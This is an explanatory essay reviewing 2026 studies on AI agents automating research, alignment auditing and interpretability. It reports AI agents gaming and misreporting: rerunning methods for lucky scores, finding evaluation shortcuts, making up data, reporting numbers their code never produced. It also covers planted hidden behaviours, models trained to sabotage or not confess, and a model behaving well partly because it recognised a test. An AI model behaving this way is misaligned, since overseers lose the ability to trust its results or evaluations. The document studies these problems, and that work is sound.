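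To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

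Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 methods, so some of it is luck. If the scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 5 points better than it was. The results are therefore stronger evidence that cheap, repeated experiments are valuable than that the agents are good at designing any single one. An hour of an agent's work cost about $4, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

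Starting from a human idea did not help the agents either. Thirty runs that began with one did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. All of the agents had read a survey of published methods, though, so they may already have known much of what was in the human ideas. In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, varied starting directions helped a lot. Perhaps Opus 4.8 needs less direction than Opus 4.6 did, or perhaps the survey gave the agents enough direction.

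The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent reran an unchanged method to try to get a better score by luck. A good method can fail a small test by chance, and a useless one can pass if it is tested enough times. If each try has a 5% chance of a false success, 20 tries have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Instructions can encourage the same mistake. Suwannik told his agent to stop as soon as it beat a published result, and it stopped at the first improvement even when the margin was tiny.

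An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures. Chen and colleagues now say explicitly that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

### Is an automatic score the dividing line?

These studies suggest that agents do well on verifiable tasks and badly on open-ended ones. Kirgis and colleagues broadly agree, and their earlier work supports this view, since a similar agent built and released an iPhone app without help. Anthropic describes the weak-to-strong project as open-ended, but Wen and colleagues call it "outcome-gradable", which puts it closer to verifiable tasks such as speeding up training code. However, a score doesn't guarantee success, and agents can fail at open-ended research for reasons largely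 unrelated to the lack of a score.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five papers that major conferences had singled out in 2025, removed each paper's new method, and kept the data, older methods and scoring code. Agents had to invent a method that beat the older ones. Every task had an automatic score, yet an agent running on GPT-5 succeeded in only 1 of 15 runs. That run also beat the published method on one measure, 0.589 to 0.463, but scored below the older method on another. On average, the agent completed about a quarter of the smaller tasks that made up each project.

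Garikaparthi and colleagues then told the agent the core idea of each published method, but it still could not beat the older methods. In one run, the program meant to generate extra training examples never produced any, and the final score was 71, compared with 4,101 for the published method. So the agent's main problem was carrying out ideas, almost the reverse of what Kirgis and colleagues found with Opus 4.8.

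Limited budgets may partly explain the failure, but the age of the models probably matters more. Each run had 12 hours and $10 of model credits, and the agent made about eight attempts at the main task, far fewer than the roughly 150 methods behind each winner in Chen and colleagues' study. But when Garikaparthi and colleagues doubled the time and money for the best run on each task, the results did not improve. Even the newest agents in their study, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were unreliable, and they predate the agents in the other studies.

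*Automating ML for Science* (2026) later tested four agents, using newer models, on 20 scored science benchmarks. On average, the agents improved on strong published results. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest mean improvement, at 10.4%. Three benchmarks account for about 60% of that gain, and its average improvement on the other 17 was just under 5%. The tasks differ from those in *ResearchGym*, so the results can't be compared directly, but they are consistent with agents making better use of a score once their engineering is reliable.

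In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents choose their own research questions and write 117 papers across 13 areas of computer science, at about $9 per paper. An AI reviewer that saw only the papers gave those by Claude Code an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as a typical human submission to ICLR, a leading conference. But these scores are weak evidence of quality, because the AI reviewer rated accepted human papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers rated them 1.52 points higher.

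Scores fell when reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. Some experiments were too small, some left out parts of the plan, and some papers reported numbers that did not match the agent's own output. Such mismatches appeared in 5% of papers by Codex, 31% by Claude Code and 77% by Moonshot AI's Kimi Code. But many of the Codex papers were small pilot studies, a weakness that Kirgis and colleagues later found in stronger models.

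Open-ended tasks can include verifiable parts. Comparing a number in a paper with the number in a results file is easy to automate, and the mismatches survived because nothing required the agents to do it. Deciding whether a pilot study is large enough to support its conclusion is harder to automate, because the answer depends on how large an effect would matter and what else could explain the result.

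It may be more useful to compare how quickly and easily someone can discover that a conclusion is wrong. Wen and colleagues' agents also ran quick, small-scale experiments before committing to full training, and the researchers considered this a strength. A bad idea that passed the quick test would still score poorly, and because nine agents shared their findings, others could revisit an idea that one had wrongly rejected. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such checks, so when they wrongly rejected a hypothesis, their later work built on the mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a more serious version of this problem in AI safety research, where both people and agents could miss systematic errors and become confident in an unsafe system.

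This distinction also explains why Wen and colleagues expect human effort to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing the evaluations on which agents try to raise their scores. In the business-plan example, an agent could now try hundreds of sentences and would probably find one that gets the chatbot to catch more than 70% of planted mistakes. The researcher would still have to check that the planted mistakes resemble the ones users make, keep some plans hidden from the agent, and include enough sound plans that a sentence that makes the chatbot object to everything would score poorly. Wen and colleagues took similar precautions, but their agents still found four kinds of shortcut that the team had not foreseen.

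## Interpreting systems whose workings cannot be read directly

After a well-designed experiment on a language model, the researcher still has to work out why the model behaved as it did. Even the people who built it often can't say, because training, not a programmer, set the numbers inside it. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 70 billion of them. Anyone with a copy can look up every number and repeat every calculation, but most behaviours depend on a great many numbers at once.

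A programmer could work out what every line of agent-written software means, but cognitive debt, the gradual loss of that understanding, can make the software a black box in practice. *You and Your Research Agent*, an account by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes a vicious cycle in which an application becomes too complex for people to debug, so they need agents for every later change and understand the code even less. Goodfire worries less about unread experimental results because researchers can carry on with related questions without them, but this stops being true once someone builds on an unread result that is wrong.

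### Describing, predicting and explaining

A description reports a result, such as "the copy trained on flattering replies scored 5 points lower than the plain one." A prediction states what will happen in a new case, such as "a copy trained on twice as many flattering replies will lose about 10 points." An explanation identifies what caused the drop, and therefore what would remove it.

A researcher can predict a model's errors without being able to explain them. Suppose the flattering copy's wrong answers tend to be short. Length would help predict which answers are wrong, but making the model write longer answers might not correct any of them. Prediction is enough if a company only wants to flag unreliable answers, but to recover the lost accuracy, it needs to know the cause. The best evidence for that usually comes from changing the suspected cause while keeping everything else the same.

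### Testing behaviour, looking inside and reading logs

A researcher can test a model's behaviour without access to its internals by changing one thing in a request and comparing the replies. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. Sending such a model the same business plan from an Anthropic researcher and from someone at another company would isolate the effect of the employer. Praise in a single reply would reveal little, because the plan might be good.

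The hard part is thinking to vary the user's employer. An AI agent that could only chat with the model rarely thought of this. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave the agent a tool that made the model write the user's side of conversations, and the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

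Researchers with a copy of a model can also study its internal representations, the patterns of numbers that stand for words, topics and other concepts as it processes text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) present a new tool for this, developed at Anthropic. They started from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically, and looked for a similar division in language models.

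Their tool, the Jacobian lens, takes the numbers at a middle stage of the model's processing, *h*, and estimates which words they dispose the model to say, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in *h* would shift the numbers at the final stage, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts to get a matrix *J*. The model already has a matrix *W* that turns its final numbers into a score for every word in its vocabulary. To get word scores for the middle stage, the lens calculates *W* × norm(*Jh*), where "norm" is a standard rescaling. Without the averaging, the scores would mix the model's general disposition to say a word with whatever it was doing in one particular text.

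When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". These words alone don't establish whether the underlying representations affect behaviour, so Gurnee and colleagues also removed some of the representations to see what changed. During some safety tests the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could cause malicious behaviour that had been absent. This is evidence that the model had behaved well partly because it had recognised a test. The lens can only show concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its output for roughly the first third of the model is mostly uninterpretable.

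Logs are useful for understanding a puzzling agent because they record each step it took. In *AuditBench*, one tool lets the agent make a model continue raw text instead of replying in a chat. Adding the tool left the agent's success rate unchanged at about 35%, but the logs showed that the agent never used it in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When another program generated varied prompts for the tool and gave the agent the results, success rose to 58%.

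An agent's logged actions are better evidence than the reasons it gives for them. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, cites research showing that a model's written reasoning does not reliably reflect what happens inside it.

### What a 5-point drop could mean

Once the researcher in the flattery study has ruled out the scoring program, changing the test can separate the three remaining explanations for the drop in accuracy:

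| Possible explanation | Further test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model favours agreeable answers | Separate the questions whose correct answer is unwelcome | Most of the drop is on those questions |
| The model answers too quickly | Have both copies write out their working first | The drop shrinks |
| The model has lost the knowledge | Do both of the above, and reword the questions | The drop remains, on all kinds of question |

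The results may be harder to interpret than this, because writing out the working could also help a model that tends to give agreeable answers. The agreeable answer may conflict with the facts the model has just written down. If the drop shrinks in that test, the researcher still needs to check whether it originally occurred mostly on unwelcome answers.

The Jacobian lens could provide separate evidence. Suppose the flattering copy names Sydney as Australia's capital, but the lens shows "Canberra" at a middle stage. The model may know the right answer and fail to give it. But "Canberra" could also appear because the question mentions Australia, so the researcher should check whether it is just as prominent when the question is about Australia's largest city. If it is, seeing "Canberra" is weak evidence that the model knows the capital.

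All of these tests examine what changed in the model. They don't establish that flattery caused the change, because any narrow training can damage a model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models that showed the same planted behaviour 71% of the time, although one had begun to repeat itself in ordinary conversation.

The comparison copy trained on plain replies only partly guards against this. If the original model already wrote plainly, training on plain replies would barely change it, while training on flattering ones would change it a lot. The size of that change might cause the damage, whatever the replies contained.

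To find out, the researcher could train the flattering copy more gently. Wang and colleagues recommend blending the trained model back towards the original by setting each number to (1 − *q*) times its original value plus *q* times its trained value, with *q* between 0 and 1. If the model flatters as often as before at *q* = 0.7, but the drop in accuracy falls from 5 points to 1, most of the damage came from the way the researcher trained the model. If the drop stays near 5 points, flattery is a more likely cause. The researcher could also train a copy to write in another unfamiliar style, such as legal prose. If that copy loses 5 points too, the effect isn't specific to flattery.

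### Agents that search for planted behaviours

Researchers can most easily measure how well AI does this work when they already know the answer, so they plant a behaviour in a model and have an agent look for it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that one of the company's agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel. Another agent had to find a single model's hidden goal. According to a secondhand summary in Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, it succeeded in 10 to 13% of attempts, or 42% when a further agent pooled the findings of several investigations. Three of four human teams had previously worked out the same model's goal.

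In *AuditBench*, a much larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, each in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained all 56 models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per run about what was wrong with it. With only a chat window, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The success rate averaged 22.2% across tool sets for the hardest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

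Allowing ten guesses is generous, because a real auditor would also need to know which guess to act on. But Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so stronger ones would probably do better.

The agent easily found behaviours that appear in almost every reply, such as flattery. It was much worse at noticing that a model defers to users who are wrong, which it found in 17 of 64 runs. When it also had summaries of conversations held by another auditing program, the number rose to 41.

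Some of the failures came from misinterpretation. One model became peppier as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the agent misread it as sycophancy. Another tool altered models to make them more honest, but they often confessed to faults they did not have, which the agent then spent its time investigating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is easy but coming up with the right one is hard.

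People can work with such agents rather than compete with them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time. But the saboteurs were not trained to hide, so the task was easier than the one in *AuditBench*.

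### Agents that study a model's internals

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent detailed comparison between agents and experts. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate signals called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Ten agents searched 131,072 features in Google's Gemma 2 for the one that best represented a given concept, such as cats or Portuguese text. The agents wrote their own test sentences and saw how strongly features responded to each.

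The best agent scored 92.91 at finding features that distinguish texts about the concept from similar texts, close to the experts' 98.92. The gap was much wider when Tan and colleagues strengthened the chosen feature to test whether it would cause the model to produce the concept. On that test, the best agent scored 31.47 and the experts' features scored 57.75.

They also misread their own results. Claude Opus 5 sensibly compared sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but then chose a feature that responded more to the English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). In another task, however, the same model suspected that a promising "cat" feature was only detecting the letters. It tested the feature on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", got strong responses to both, and correctly rejected it.

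Goodfire's experience with earlier agents was similarly mixed. It gave one agent an open-ended request to find interesting features in Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, and the agent picked out one that Goodfire's researchers had already published. Agents also know a lot about other fields, while someone who knows only machine learning might not notice anything special about the DNA sequences TAA, TAG and TGA, which mark where a gene's protein-coding region stops.

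Goodfire found its agents biased towards optimism. They made up data when a bug blocked them, called a mediocre result "meaningful signal", and accepted 100% accuracy as a breakthrough when it came from an error. Goodfire has other agents criticise the work, and in one case GPT-5 found a mistake in Claude Sonnet 4's code. Goodfire still considers human checking the main bottleneck.

An agent that appears to rediscover a published finding may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on six published analyses of circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a task inside a model. The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, but its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could list the components of at least one circuit and their roles from memory.

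Haklay and colleagues scrambled the agent's measurements by increasing amounts to separate memory from reasoning. An agent relying only on memory would do about as well with meaningless data. The agent's accuracy held up under moderate scrambling but fell sharply once more than 70% of each measurement was noise, so memory could not fully explain its accuracy.

The agent was sometimes right when the published account was doubtful. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but the agent didn't consistently find this in its experiments. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages, and the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of them.

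Some newer systems try to correct these weaknesses. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an agent propose competing explanations and test them with controls. Better tools alone may not be enough, however. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that activation oracles, which describe a model's internal activity in words, have not clearly improved agents' performance.

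### Is there more to explain, and who should check it?

The argument that interpretation will become more valuable has two premises: more black-box systems create more to explain, and when one AI model explains another, something independent has to check the explanation.

AI is producing more unexplained behaviour, but people won't pay to explain all of it. They are most likely to pay when a mistake would be expensive, for example before a company releases a model to millions of users or spends heavily because of an experiment's result. The need for interpretation is also weaker for code than for trained networks, because people can tell the agents that wrote a confusing program to simplify it.

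There is good evidence that AI explanations need checking. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about explaining models through their internal parts, Chenhao Tan reports that agents claimed to have removed components and measured the effect, but their code showed they had not. A second copy of the same model might catch that by reading the code, but it could easily share a mistake like confusing enthusiasm with sycophancy.

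But an experiment on the model can serve as an independent check. Chenhao Tan also calls this field a "dream problem" for agents, because they can run most experiments on a computer and test many claims by altering the model. Haklay and colleagues devised a test that swaps the weights of two components. If the components really do the same job, the model's output should hardly change. On all five tasks they tested, the groupings published by human researchers scored higher than the agents' average, but the agents' best runs beat the human groupings on three.

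Researchers can also check an agent's findings by planting behaviours in a model, since they then know what the agent should find. However, a model may not reliably show the behaviour planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models against an untrained Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the relevant replies, and clearly more often than the untrained model did. Only 7 passed, so an agent that found nothing in one of the other 6 might have been correct.

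The way researchers plant a behaviour can also distort the test. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to make a decision by answering only "yes" or "no" could no longer give reasons when asked, which made them harder to audit. An auditing method could therefore look poor because the test model was damaged. Sheshadri and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training. Success at finding planted behaviours is also weaker evidence that a method can find behaviours nobody has imagined.

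Another objection to relying on people is that AI can read far more evidence. *AuditBench* involved 11,648 investigations, with 16 attempts for each combination of 56 models and 13 sets of tools. The agent wrote up to 25,000 tokens per investigation, or very roughly 19,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need up to about seven years of full-time work to read it all.

People can avoid much of that reading by sampling. Someone who read 60 randomly chosen logs from the runs that offered the text-continuation tool would find it unused in about 40 of them, which is enough to spot the problem. But if one log in 1,000 contained something alarming, reading 60 would give only a 6% chance of seeing it. Agents are better suited to finding rare events, and people can then judge whether the few logs the agents flag are alarming.

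The argument also assumes that people are good at checking, and the evidence is mixed. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports a manual review in which people judged 38% of 50 explanations that an automatic system had written for a model's features to be flawed. Yet on an automatic test of explanations, an agent scored about as well as the automatic system, and human experts scored worse than both. Either the experts' explanations were poor or the test missed flaws that people could see. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda warns that researchers easily fool themselves without an objective task to test their ideas against.

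Outside experts can help interpret these systems. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents responses to Gurnee and colleagues' work, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who had helped develop the theory behind that work. They recount several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, during which the report changed partly in response to their questions. Their contribution depended on decades of brain research, and nothing in their account suggests that it required programming.

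### Running an analysis and interpreting it

Social scientists face a similar question with ordinary data. Pepinsky's January 2026 essay, *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, describes using Claude Code for statistical analysis. Claude Code cleaned data, ran regressions and drew graphs better and faster than he could. But when he let it interpret the results, it misread basic regressions and seemed to be guessing what he wanted to hear. He estimates that in ten minutes he could get a draft article that was probably correct statistically and wrong about what the results meant. He concludes that the relative value of interpretation has risen, while the value of being able to code "has plummeted".

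Pepinsky bases this on a few cases of his own and describes the link between his prompts and the agent's interpretations as a hunch. A researcher could easily test it by giving an agent the same regression results several times, sometimes with a hint that education raises voter turnout and sometimes with a hint that it makes no difference. If the interpretation followed the hint, Pepinsky would be right about at least that agent.

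Later studies of AI models support part of Pepinsky's claim. In the study Tan and colleagues published eight months after his essay, even strong agents still misread measurements they had collected properly. But the agents in these later studies were much better at interpretation than his description suggests. Opus 5 worked out that its "cat" feature was only detecting letters, and Haklay and colleagues' agent raised a reasonable doubt about a published finding. Pepinsky also seems too confident that agents run analyses correctly, since Chenhao Tan's agents claimed experiments that were not in their code.

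His rule is to use agents for tasks that involve following rules, but not for arguments or interpretations. The sociologist Yongjun Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, argues instead that every stage of research contains some work that agents can do and some that depends on experience nobody has written down. In interpretation, for example, an agent might list rival explanations for a link between education and turnout, while a specialist might notice that one of them makes no sense in the country concerned. Zhang does not test this framework. He adds that people continued to do the interpretation through three earlier waves of automation, from statistical software to automatic text analysis, but that it is an open question whether they will this time.

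Tan and colleagues' results suggest that interpretation may not have any special difficulty that will keep holding agents back. The agents' scores closely followed the general ability of their underlying models, with a rank correlation of 0.80. That correlation is based on at most ten models, but if the pattern holds, agents will get better at interpretation as models' general ability improves.

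## Whether research judgment will be automated next

If agents get better at interpretation simply because models improve in general, the rest of their research judgment may improve too. People usually argue that judgment will lag behind coding because of how companies train models. A model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the successful kind more likely. This works well for programs, which either pass their tests or fail them. It is much harder to check whether the flattery study was worth doing, because it would take months to run and perhaps years to influence any company. Judgment should therefore improve more slowly than coding. People who expect human judgment to keep its value add that this gap will last long enough to plan a career around.

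### The case for a lag

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), David Africa made this case for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He lists five properties that determine how soon AI automates a research task: how easily people can verify the output, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the task combines. These properties tend to go together, so he sorts the work into four kinds.

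| Kind of work | Example | Expectation in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Near-full automation within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work in one field | Designing a new test for sycophancy | Agents handle week-long empirical tasks by mid-2027, if recent trends hold |
| Formalisation | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps a twofold gain from brainstorming with AI, but no step change within 18 months |
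| Strategic judgment | Deciding what the field should work on | Probably the last to go |

Formalisation is similar to question formulation, and Africa thinks it is where most of his team's research is stuck. An AI system can suggest 20 ways to make a concern precise, but someone still has to notice which ones leave out what mattered. He admits his evidence is weak. He knew of hardly any measurements of formalisation, and his main evidence on strategic judgment was that nobody had claimed to automate it. He also says that taste might be ordinary reasoning combined with a lot of search, and that better ways of checking claims about alignment could suddenly speed things up.

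Later evidence mostly fits the order he predicted. By July, in the experiment where Africa graded a paper, agents were doing all the engineering but failing at the choice of experiments. He knew that an AI had written the paper, so his rejection of it is not independent support for his forecast. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

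A much larger experiment found a similar pattern. Almost 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in 12 weeks on alphaXiv, a website for research papers, according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with similar human papers without knowing which were which. The agents' studies scored higher for experimental rigour (9.02 out of 10 against 7.00) but lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45) and significance (7.04 against 7.34). People had set the general directions, and the agents often chose familiar topics or small variations on existing tests. AI judges are unreliable on novelty and significance, so the small gaps in those scores could be wrong in either direction.

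### Progress without a score

If models improve fastest at work that is easy to check, they should improve more slowly when they have no score to aim at. Jaffe and Sherburn tested something close to this in their study of how well models choose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, matched the experts' results with less than half their computing power, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The researchers then withheld the scoring program from two other models in four of the eight tasks, so those models had to guess what a good result would look like.

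Without the score, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by more than half, from 0.14 to 0.057, although with four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. Opus 5's multiplier was 8 times Opus 4.5's with the score and about 9.5 times without it, so there is no sign that models improve more slowly when they can't see a score. Since the best models' multiplier has been doubling about every 3 months, halving it is equivalent to a lag of about 3 months. Given the uncertainty in the Opus 5 estimate, its lag could be anywhere from zero to about 7 months.

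These tasks are still much better defined than choosing a research question, because someone else chose the problem and a hidden score existed even when the models couldn't see it. The rapid doubling also depends on the measure. Models now reach an expert's result much sooner, but their final results, regardless of the computing power used, have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023 with no acceleration.

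Jaffe and Sherburn also found a weakness in how AI models decide which results to trust. The strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This looks more like a lack of habit than of ability. When the researchers made Opus 5 keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down predictions in advance and listed reasons to stop an experiment early. Its multiplier rose by 38%, though the interval runs from a 14% fall to a 118% gain.

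Matching the ideas researchers publish may be a poor measure of a model's taste. Zhong and colleagues tested six models, and the two that finished training before 2026 came closer to the ideas researchers published that year than the four newer ones did. The older two reached 26% of the human level, compared with 14% for the others, even though the newer models might have seen some of the papers. This seems to contradict the idea that taste improves along with a model's other abilities. But the model that matched the most human ideas, Llama 4 Scout, also got the lowest overall rating from expert reviewers, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the newer models, got 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers. Each model's rating comes from only 16 proposals.

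### Learning taste from citations

New research decisions take a lot of work to check, but old ones have had time to produce results. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as a measure of those results. They made about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. Training rewarded a model for picking the more cited paper after reading both titles and abstracts.

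Tong and colleagues tested the models on each pair in both orders and counted only answers that were right both times, so guessing would score 25%. Training raised the accuracy of a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B, from 69.7% to 82.7%. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the training period. A version trained only on computer science also improved by 3.4 points in mathematics and 6.5 in physics. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without special training, which suggests that much of this ability may come with general capability.

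However, picking the more cited of two finished papers is easier than choosing a project. An abstract usually reports what the researchers found, but someone deciding whether to run the flattery study doesn't yet know whether accuracy will fall. The comparison also leaves out pairs with similar citation counts, and citations partly reflect fashion.

Tong and colleagues then used the trained judge to train a second model. This model proposed several follow-up ideas to a paper, the judge compared them in pairs, and training rewarded the ideas that won most often. In comparisons judged by three leading AI models, the resulting ideas beat the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. When the second model was trained with a judge that had learned nothing from citations, its ideas still won 73% of the time, so about three quarters of the gain over 50% did not depend on the citation training. The second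 model may mostly have learned to write ideas that appeal to AI judges. Nobody carried out the ideas, and earlier AI-written ideas lost much or all of their advantage when researchers carried them out.

Forecasting is another kind of judgment whose results arrive late but are easy to score. AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Choosing a project is more like answering a conditional question, such as what a laboratory would learn if it ran the flattery study. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts expect gradual improvement.

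Research judgment is also hard to automate because nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have shown. A company can solve this problem only for cheap experiments, by running the rejected ones too and training models on all the results. Models may therefore learn to choose small experiments before they learn to choose research programmes.

### When the researcher took a wrong turn

AI companies also have private records of their own research decisions. Anthropic reviewed Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a wrong turn that the session later recovered from. Various Claude models were given only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which was also given the rest of the session, judged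 whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. It rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, as better 51% of the time. By April 2026, the figure had risen to 64% with Mythos Preview.

Anthropic points out that it deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better, so this is not a like-for-like comparison. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time, according to a footnote.

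Real research contains both kinds of moment. If a fraction *x* of decisions are wrong turns and the rest are strong moves, a model with these rates would win 0.64*x* + 0.20(1 − *x*) of the time. This is more than half only if *x* is above 0.30/0.44, or about 68%. If 30% of decisions were wrong turns, the model would win 33% of the time. With 129 moments, the 64% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the threshold could be anywhere between 57% and 84%. Many ordinary decisions are probably neither clear mistakes nor strong moves, and Anthropic gives no figures for those.

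A model that does worse than a researcher overall could still be a useful adviser if the researcher knew when to listen to it. But people who have just made a mistake usually don't know it. A researcher who always followed the model would correct many of their mistakes but also spoil most of their good decisions.

The results also depend heavily on the judge. Anthropic ran the second test to check for bias, and it rules out a judge that always prefers the AI's suggestion, but not one influenced by hindsight. In the first test, the judge had evidence that the researcher's direction had gone badly, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so almost any sensible alternative might have looked better. In the second, the judge had evidence that the researcher's direction had gone well. A judge that relied mainly on the outcome would produce the same contrast even if models and researchers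 had equally good judgment.

Hindsight is a less convincing explanation for the rise from 51% to 64%, because the test used the same moments for both models. But a Claude judge might be biased toward the writing style of newer Claude models. A more informative test would carry out both suggestions in a sample of sessions, or have researchers compare them without knowing which came from the model.

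### How much taste does progress need?

AI models' judgment could lag for years without slowing AI research much. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Jaffe and Sherburn saw similar progress in their experiments. They had an AI model with web access classify 540 of the solutions other models submitted, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts' solutions had none either, and 72% of them combined known methods without changing them.

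METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on the speed of this kind of research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, researchers mainly used AI as an assistant and remained in control, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as writing that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. So AI appears to have roughly doubled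 the pace of progress without replacing researchers' judgment.

Outsiders can't check this estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that its index of progress may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify. If AI improves fastest on such tasks, the index would show more progress than research as a whole is making.

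Faster incremental research also creates more decisions. Anthropic says its employees now use AI to produce far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so someone has to choose among them. But models are quickly getting better at choosing which of several known methods to try next. Researchers whose judgment is mostly of this kind are less protected from automation than those who can recognise an important new direction.

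### The comparison with prompt engineering

People have been wrong before about which skill AI would not replace. Philip Su (2026), in *"Taste" Will Not Save You*, compares faith in taste with the prediction, two years earlier, that "prompt engineering" would be the lasting profession in software. Prompt engineering meant wording a request so that a model gave a useful answer. Software developers did write more and more prompts, as predicted, but models soon got good enough to understand clumsy ones.

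Careful wording mostly made up for the models' weaknesses, so it lost value as those weaknesses disappeared. But choosing a research question also depends on what people want to know and which harms worry them, and a more capable model doesn't settle that on its own. The model could, however, ask people about these things and turn their answers into a good question. People would then only have to say what they care about, which takes much less skill than formulating research questions does now.

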